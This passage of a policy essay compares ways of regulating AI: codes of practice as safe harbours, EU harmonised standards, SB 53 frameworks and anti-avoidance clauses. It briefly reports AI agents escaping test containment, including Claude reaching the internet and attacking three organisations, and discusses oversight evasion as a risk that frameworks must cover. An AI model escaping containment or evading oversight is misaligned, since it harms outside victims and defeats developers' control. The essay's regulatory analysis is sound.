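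| Precise rules with an anti-avoidance clause | Legislature | Compliance, unless the clause applies | Uncertainty about when the clause applies |

### A regulator's code as a safe harbour

Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act, the Health and Safety Executive can approve codes of practice with a minister's consent. Departing from a code is not a crime in itself. But if prosecutors show that an employer failed to follow a relevant part of it, the court must treat the duty as breached unless the employer met it in some other way. The Executive tells employers that following a code is enough for the matters it covers. The owner of a cooling system like the Science Museum's can therefore follow the code on legionella, or use another method and be ready to show that it meets the duty.

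The Online Safety Act 2023 gives platforms firmer protection. A platform counts as complying with a safety duty if it takes the measures that Ofcom's code recommends for that duty. A platform that takes other measures must record them and explain how they meet the duty. The protection does not cover the separate duty to assess risks. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Ofcom's review of the first year's assessments found that many providers left out important information about governance or did not make clear who was responsible.

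Companies may treat the code as the most they have to do. Suppose a platform's own assessment finds that strangers are using a new feature to approach children, and Ofcom's code has no measure for that feature. The platform can follow the code, leave the feature unchanged and still count as complying. The Online Safety Act Network, a campaign group, has made this objection. Ofcom can add measures, and in June 2025 it proposed some on livestreaming, three months after its first codes took effect. But each addition requires evidence and a public consultation, so the code can lag behind platforms, which can launch a feature in a week.

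When a code acts as a ceiling on care, the harm this does depends on where the code is set. In the worked example used earlier, where the best level of care is 9, a company that can rely on a code set at 7 takes exactly 7. Care and expected harm then total 19.5, against a minimum of 19.0, which is about the same loss as under mild uncertainty. A code set at 4 raises the total to 24.0. A code can also increase care by companies that could not pay for the harm they might cause. The company with assets of 30 took only 4.8 units of care under a mildly vague duty. It would follow a code set at 7, because following it would cost 7, while ignoring it would cost about 10 in care and expected damages.

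Regulators can create a weaker safe harbour without a statute. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes British duties in finance and data protection that look absolute because they require a firm to achieve a stated outcome. But the regulators' enforcement policies state or imply that a firm that fails despite following their guidance will only have to put the failure right. The article concludes that, in practice, these duties require more than reasonable care but much less than guaranteed success.

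A legislature could reduce the risk that companies treat compliance as a ceiling by withdrawing the protection when a company knows about a danger. But companies would then have a reason not to look for dangers. The same article warns that some will prefer ignorance because thorough monitoring already produces evidence that regulators can use against them. The legislature would therefore also need to impose a duty to investigate and provide lighter treatment for companies that report what they find. Britain's data protection regulator already promises to take self-reporting into account.

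### Technical standards and the presumption of conformity

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems follow a method that the EU has long used for toys and machinery. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, contrasts it with a system in which a public authority evaluates and authorises each product. It works in four steps:

1. The legislature writes broad requirements, such as an "appropriate level" of accuracy.
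2. The European Commission asks Europe's standards bodies for technical standards that explain how to meet them.
3. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard".
4. A provider that follows the standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements the standard covers. It completes an assessment, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.

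The presumption shifts the work of proof to the authority, which can still show that a system breaks the law but has to find the fault itself. A provider may show compliance without following the standard, but this usually costs more and is less certain. The provider carries out the assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists.

The Commission had asked for the AI standards by April 2025, but the first reference to one appeared in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the announcement to the 19th. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management and gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Article 17 requires a provider to have a quality management system, including a strategy for complying with the law. A provider that follows EN 18286 gets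 no presumption that its system is accurate, that its data are suitable or that a human can oversee the system.

The delay forced the EU to change the law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to allow time for standards. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to listed uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Commission originally proposed tying the delay to the readiness of the standards. The final dates are fixed, so the duties could still begin before the standards are complete.

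Providers could also game the new deadlines. A system already in service when the rules take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A provider could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and then avoid major changes, including safety improvements.

A company can also have an approved quality management system and sell a substandard product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants under the EU's medical device rules after a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. The company was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the certifier's announced visits. French inspectors discovered this in 2010. By then, roughly 300,000 women had the company's implants. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants,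 though it had to act on signs of a problem. When a provider assesses its own AI system, no certifier visits at all.

AI agents add a further difficulty because they may behave differently after the assessment. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. An assessor who had tested it only at Anthropic would have learned little about how it would behave at the newspaper.

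Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that industry's role in writing the standards could weaken the Act. Outsiders have trouble judging whether this is happening. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

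Companies can also test a product under a regulator's supervision in a "regulatory sandbox". Ahern points out that a sandbox neither relaxes the rules nor provides a presumption of conformity at the end. A company that mainly wants legal certainty will therefore wait for the standard, although regulators would learn more if it used the sandbox.

### What signing the EU's Code of Practice changes

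No harmonised standard yet covers general-purpose models, so developers use the Code of Practice instead. The AI Act lets them rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists, but only a standard brings a presumption of conformity. A developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Signing the Code changes how a developer proves compliance with the Act, but not what the Act requires. The Commission has said that it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the Code, and that other developers may receive more requests for information. It must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory that breaks a commitment has not automatically broken the Act, but it loses its easiest way to show compliance.

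*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, saying in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

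The Code is still fairly general, and the Commission has begun to add detail. Commitment 8 of the Code covers who manages systemic risk inside the company, and its first measure names four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns that measure into a detailed checklist, drawing on legal interpretation and on practice in other safety-critical industries. It offers only priorities for the measures on resources and a "healthy risk culture". This division seems sensible, because an inspector can check whether somebody is responsible for a given risk, but a company could satisfy every item on a culture checklist while its staff were afraid to report problems.

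### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, reads the requests as a sign that the Office expects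 a company to have signed the Code or to have another way of complying ready.

Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. The duty to publish a summary is one of the Act's more precise ones, and the Commission had issued a template for it in 2025. Clear wording was evidently not enough to ensure compliance, although some of these companies may have only older models, for which the Act allows until August 2027.

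The Hugging Face attack produced the first dispute about the Act's reach. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' escapes. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told journalists the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

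The official's reading is awkward because a developer would have no duty to contain a model until containment had failed. A stronger argument is that the Act requires developers of the largest models to assess risks that may arise from development as well as from use. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar approach, in which the breach would be a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

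According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies, although some news reports had already described an investigation. The Commission had not announced any fines under these rules.

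### Holding developers to their own promises

California's SB 53 takes the detail from the developer. Since January 2026 a large frontier developer has had to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover a list of subjects, including how the developer:

- decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous
- chooses safeguards and checks whether they work
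- uses outside assessors
- protects model weights from theft
- manages risks from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model evades oversight.

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

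This design uses what developers know about their own models and, like OpenAI's public assurances, gives a court a text to compare with the developer's conduct. But SB 53 specifies which subjects a framework must cover, not how safe the developer has to be, and no official approves the framework. One developer might promise to "take appropriate steps to contain agents" during testing, while another promises to keep test agents off the internet and have a person answer every alarm within 15 minutes. If each ignores an alarm for an hour and lets an agent escape, only the second has clearly broken its framework, even though it may have been the more careful developer.

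The February 2026 complaint against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on wording of this kind. The watchdog group said that OpenAI's framework required particular safeguards for any model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the passage was ambiguous and was meant to cover only models that could also act by themselves for long periods. If courts accept such replies, developers benefit from ambiguity. Courts could instead interpret an unclear promise against the company that wrote it, as they often do with insurance policies.

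Developers can also weaken their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic, citing competition from other developers, dropped a commitment not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. There is no sign that SB 53 prompted the change. The law allows such changes if the developer publishes its reasons, which at least makes them visible.

California's $1 million penalty is too small to have much effect on what developers promise in their frameworks or how carefully they follow them. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. A higher Californian penalty would make developers follow their frameworks more carefully, but it would also give them more reason to promise less. Minimum requirements for the content of frameworks would weaken the incentive to promise less, as would review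 by an official. The EU's Code comes closer to providing such review than California's law does, because signatories must send their frameworks to the AI Office.

The fall in reported pollution at American factories that had to write plans is mildly encouraging, but the history of safety cases is less so. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the document was full of errors and had left about 40% of the hazards "open". Those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork. The Ministry of Defence had accepted it, so outside review helps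 only if the reviewer is willing to find fault.

### Precise rules with an anti-avoidance clause

Tax codes are full of precise rules, and advisers look for ways around them. Many countries have therefore added a general anti-avoidance clause, which lets the authorities cancel a tax advantage that satisfies the words of the law but defeats its purpose. Canadian courts ask whether there was a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer arranged the transaction mainly to get it, and whether the result defeats the purpose of the rules the taxpayer relied on.

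In *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada applied the clause to a failing drug company with about C$90 million of unused losses and other deductions. Canadian law stops a company from using such losses against a new business's profits after someone acquires "control" of the company, which generally means most of the votes. An investor used a contract to obtain nearly all the practical benefits of control without acquiring a majority of votes. The Court accepted that the investor had not acquired control, but refused the deductions because the arrangement defeated the rule's purpose.

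A court can use the clause to enforce a rule's purpose only if it can tell what that purpose was. In 2021 the same court declined to apply the clause to a company that had moved to Luxembourg and escaped Canadian tax on a gain of more than C$380 million. The judges thought that Canada had knowingly accepted such results when it signed its tax treaty with Luxembourg.

There is little evidence on how much general anti-avoidance clauses change behaviour. Sidney Leung and colleagues (2019) found that Chinese companies avoided less tax after China adopted such a clause in 2008, but the same law cut the main corporate tax rate from 33% to 25%, which also made avoidance less worthwhile. These clauses can discourage legitimate tax planning too, so Britain limited its 2013 version to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority must consult an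 independent panel before applying it. These limits protect ordinary taxpayers from surprises but leave milder avoidance outside the rule.

The EU's Digital Markets Act already forbids technology companies to split up their services in order to stay below the thresholds that trigger the Act. An AI law could similarly forbid a developer to arrange its training mainly to escape a compute threshold. The Canadian questions could then be applied to the earlier example of a developer that cut a training run to stay below the European threshold. The developer gained a benefit by escaping the extra duties, and its planning records would show why it made the cut. The cut would frustrate the law's purpose if the resulting model was as dangerous as the one it replaced.

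Motive is the hardest of these to prove, because a developer might also choose a smaller training run to save money. The European Commission avoids this problem because it can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, whatever the developer's reason for using less compute. An anti-avoidance clause would be more useful in California and New York, where officials have no such power. Like the clauses on drug analogues, it would bring back some uncertainty, but mostly for companies that had looked for a way around the rule.

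### Starting with principles and adding rules later

These combinations can also change over time, as Schuett and colleagues proposed in 2024. Policymakers would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent assessors would closely monitor how developers did this, perhaps by reviewing safety cases or working permanently in developers' offices. Meanwhile, governments would hire enough experts to evaluate the findings. As good practice emerged, more of the requirements would become rules.

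The proposal varies the level of detail by requirement. Lawmakers could already specify what information developers must report about their models. Methods for preventing misuse change quickly, so a standards body should set an objective, such as a level of resistance to users who try to trick a model into breaking its rules, and let developers choose how to meet it. Schuett and colleagues warn against too much detail even in voluntary standards.

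They rest the proposal on seven assumptions and accept that lawmakers might prefer more rules if some prove false.

| Assumption in 2024 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Supported. California's 2025 definition of an incident did not clearly cover the Hugging Face attack |
| Many safety practices are immature | Mixed. The Commission could write a checklist for allocating responsibility, but developers failed to contain test agents |
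| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Little direct evidence |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | California alleges this of OpenAI, but no court has ruled |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Supported. The Commission has had to ask developers how many incidents occurred |
| Regulators can judge practices better than they can write detailed rules | Untested. The Commission has not published a judgement on any developer's practices |
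| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Plausible for the largest, less so for smaller ones |

The proposal depends most on supervision, because a broad principle leaves the decision with the developer if the regulator cannot judge whether a safety case is sound. Supervision is also where events have been least favourable to the proposal. Uuk describes an open letter in which several campaign groups and researchers argue that the EU's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask for officials who can verify claims about compute and test results. Lawfare cites a report in which Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

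No jurisdiction has tried the whole sequence. California rejected a general duty of care and adopted company-written frameworks without a supervisor to approve them. The EU has come closer with the largest models, moving from a broad duty to a code and then to a checklist for one part of the code. The delay to its high-risk rules supports Schuett and colleagues, because writing good detail took much longer than lawmakers had expected. But it also shows a practical limit to their plan, because the EU already had broad requirements in law and postponed them instead of applying them without the standards.

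Schuett and colleagues say that their plan suits a few rich developers whose products are poorly understood, and that most AI companies need lighter treatment. The high-risk rules cover thousands of ordinary businesses, for which legal certainty matters more. The delay is therefore weaker evidence about frontier AI than it first appears. American nuclear regulators also worked in a different order, starting with detailed rules written by their own experts and adding broader principles later. The same order could work for AI if governments employed comparable experts.

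Principles are also supposed to prevent box-ticking. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft helped to fund, argues that the AI Act's process rules encourage it. An official can confirm that a company ran a test, completed a document or reported an incident without judging whether the company did it well. Following the rules improves safety only if lawmakers correctly predicted which processes would prevent harm. Yet Ahern describes the same Act as based on principles and complains that companies cannot tell how it applies to them.

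Both descriptions are partly right. The Act specifies which processes and documents must exist, but is vague about how safe the result has to be. For example, a business that uses a high-risk system must assign suitably competent people to oversee it. An inspector can easily find their names and training certificates, but needs judgement to decide whether they could stop a failing system. So even a broad principle can lead to box-ticking if inspectors ask only for documents. American judges did much the same when they accepted grievance procedures as evidence of fair treatment.

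*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes relying more on technical limits on what an AI agent can do and less on policies for reviewing its actions afterwards. An inspector could test such a limit directly. If an agent has no authority to make payments, for example, the inspector could tell it to send money and see whether the payment goes through.
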